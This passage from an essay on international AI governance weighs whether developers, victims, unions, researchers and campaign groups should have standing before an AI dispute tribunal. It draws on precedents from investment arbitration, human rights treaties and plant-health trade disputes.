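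Keeping companies out would not remove the danger, because disputes between states can involve the same evidence, but it would limit who sees that evidence. Under full standing, a developer challenging a ban would expect to see the intelligence behind it, and might be close to a rival government. In 2017 an investment tribunal let a Chinese state-owned construction company bring a claim against Yemen because it had acted as a commercial contractor. The same approach would let a state-controlled AI developer bring a case against the United States and ask for American evidence.

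A treaty could let governments withhold security information, as the WTO's main agreement on goods does, but the developer might then lose without learning why. The objection is therefore strong against full standing and complaints from rivals, but much weaker against a technical review in which only the experts see the records.

Critics also find it unfair that investment treaties give companies rights but impose few duties on them. States can partly correct this imbalance by bringing counterclaims. Burlington, an American oil company, won about $380 million from Ecuador in 2017 for the expropriation of its investment, but the same tribunal ordered it to pay Ecuador about $42 million, mainly for environmental damage. Ecuador could rely on its own environmental law. An AI tribunal would need similar duties that it could apply to companies, and many countries have not enacted any. A licence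 could impose them, as seabed miners' contracts do. Drafters can meet this objection more easily than the others to standing, provided that they set out companies' duties before granting them rights.

### Would governments still join?

Some governments have left the Energy Charter Treaty partly because companies could sue them under it. The 1994 treaty protects investments in energy, including fossil fuels, through investor–state arbitration. France, Germany and Poland withdrew in 2023 and the EU in 2025, largely because they thought the treaty was incompatible with their climate policies. Investments made before a country leaves stay protected for another 20 years, which is likely to make governments more careful about the next such treaty.

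An AI agreement would be hard to negotiate even without this problem. Ian Bremmer said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that there is "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI, according to GZERO Media. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the UN's reliance on consensus tends to weaken agreements, and notes that the United States has withdrawn from several international bodies and agreements.

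Drafters could put company standing in an optional protocol, a separate text that governments may accept or ignore. The UN's main treaty on civil and political rights works this way. More than 170 countries have joined the treaty, and over 110 of them have also accepted a protocol that lets individuals file complaints against their governments. The United States has joined the treaty but not the protocol, and China has joined neither. An optional protocol for AI would let reluctant governments join the agreement, but it would leave companies unable to file against the United States and China, the two governments whose decisions matter most to the industry.

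### Should companies have to answer complaints?

The argument for making companies respondents is that the developer controls the model, keeps the logs and can switch the system off. This argument does not depend on letting companies sue. Chesterman writes that users have an interest in restraining AI but no leverage, and that the technology companies with leverage have no interest in restraining themselves if it costs them profits. Bremmer and Suleyman propose an international body that would deal directly with the largest companies, partly so that they cannot hide behind the country where they are incorporated. If a tribunal had had authority over OpenAI, Australia could have pursued the Medicare breach there without having to show any failure by the American government.

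Governments could use the tribunal as an excuse to regulate less. A minister could cut the national inspectorate and tell a foreign victim to take the complaint to the company. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) makes a related objection to the White House accord, which is that the companies' boards will oversee their own audits and no regulator will see the results or be able to punish anyone. Yet an international tribunal cannot seize a data centre or impose export controls, so it would need the same governments to enforce its orders.

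Other treaties show how to keep governments responsible. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, convicting a person does not affect a state's own responsibility. A 1972 convention makes a state liable for damage on the ground from any space object that it launches or that is launched from its territory, even if a private company owns the object and nobody was careless. An AI treaty could let a claimant bring a claim against the developer, its government or both, and make the government pay if the developer cannot.

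Such a clause would keep a government formally liable. It could not make the government fund its inspectors properly, but a states-only rule could not do that either. The case for making companies answerable is therefore considerably stronger than the case for letting them file claims. A company that has to answer a claim needs a fair hearing and a right to appeal, and a treaty can grant both without giving it a general right to bring cases against governments.

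### Victims, unions, researchers and campaign groups

Several of the arguments for company standing apply more strongly to individuals. A government that drops a large exporter's claim for diplomatic reasons is even more likely to drop the claim of a few hundred fraud victims. Employees may know about a secret training run that their employer has strong reasons to hide. The objection based on companies' power does not apply to these individuals, who have very little power.

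| Who | Reason to admit them | Main difficulty | A right that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Their own government may ignore them | They may be unable to trace the harm to one system | Claim for their own loss |
| Unions and employees | They see what happens inside the company | Employers may retaliate, and some grievances have nothing to do with safety | Confidential complaint about a site |
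| Researchers | They can test a model independently | They may lack access or depend on industry money | Request for a technical review |
| Campaign groups | They can act when harm is spread thinly over many people | Nobody elected them | Petition to a committee |

Bremmer and Suleyman want scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society organizations to have seats alongside the companies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would go further and let a citizens' assembly independent of governments and developers decide how fast frontier AI advances. An assembly is better suited to setting limits than to deciding whether a developer broke them, but her proposal draws attention to people whom neither companies nor campaign groups represent.

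One objection is that a tribunal open to everyone would receive more complaints than it could handle. The Aarhus committee, which hears disputes over projects such as power plants, received only about ten public complaints a year and still fell behind. An AI tribunal could receive far more because AI systems have so many users, so it would need stricter filters. It could require victims to show a serious loss and use one case to decide many similar ones.

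International law does not require treaties to give companies standing ahead of other private groups. Under the American Convention on Human Rights, any legally recognized non-governmental organization in the region can petition the Inter-American Commission. Companies themselves have no rights under the convention, as the Inter-American Court confirmed in a 2016 advisory opinion. The same opinion accepted that trade unions can hold some rights of their own under a related protocol. The system therefore protects unions but not their employers, which is nearly the reverse of investor–state arbitration.

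Giving standing to companies alone is defensible only when an international body or a government issues an order against a particular developer. That developer has a direct stake in the facts and may be the only one able to point out a mistake. Even then, the people the order protects should be able to submit evidence, since they lose if the experts wrongly lift it. If companies could challenge safety policy more broadly and the people at risk could not, the side that already has the leverage would gain a legal advantage too.

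### How far does the comparison with plant health hold?

Plant-health and AI regulators both have to use disputed estimates of risk to decide whether to let in a product that might do serious harm. Other governments may suspect that a safety rule really protects local industry. In both fields, a common technical standard could narrow the argument to facts that experts can check.

Some proposals for AI look a lot like import conditions for fruit. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. An American developer that failed the tests would be in much the same position as a mango exporter whose treatment the importing country does not accept. The lesson that a respondent should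 not be able to veto the experts applies directly to these proposals.

The comparison with plant health is weaker on the standards themselves. Plant-health authorities have been agreeing on tests and treatments for decades, whereas AI companies do not even share a benchmark for danger. Fruit exporters also want to get rid of pests, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may be closely tied to what the developer is selling. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Removing the risk may therefore make the product worse, which is not true of removing pests from fruit.

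There are thousands of citrus growers but only a few leading AI developers. Having so few developers would keep the number of cases down, and each could probably speak directly to a minister. But neutral experts would also be harder to find, and governments would find it harder to resist any single company. Trade associations let small growers share the cost of research, but they would be less useful in an industry where a few rivals hold most of the evidence.

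Speed also matters more in AI disputes than in trade disputes. The black-spot fungus that South Africa and the EU were arguing about in 2010 is essentially unchanged, while AI has gone from an academic specialty to systems that break into government websites. A ruling on a two-year-old model may come too late to have much practical use. Inspectors can stop a container of fruit at the port, but no ruling could have recalled the copies of Meta's first Llama model after it leaked onto the internet within days of its release in 2023.

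Plant pests and advanced AI could both do irreversible harm, but the harm from AI could be much greater. The bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* has killed millions of olive trees in southern Italy, some of them centuries old, since scientists identified it there in 2013. A government can pay the farmers and replant with resistant varieties. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, and no tribunal could compensate anyone for that. Chesterman cautions that AI has not yet produced evidence of harm as visceral as Hiroshima and that the concerns may be overblown. But if Hinton's estimate is even roughly right, wrongly lifting a safety order could do far more harm than wrongly imposing one, so companies should have a weaker right to have such orders suspended in AI than in plant health.

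Military interest is perhaps the biggest difference. A mango treatment has little military use, but Bremmer and Suleyman point out that the systems that drive cars can also drive tanks. Military rivals can still agree on narrow points, as the United States and China did in November 2024 when they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. They would be much less likely to let a foreign company question the capabilities of a model that their own forces use. Governments would probably exclude military systems from any dispute procedure, as the Council of Europe's convention does, and then argue about whether the exclusion covers a model that both hospitals and armies use.
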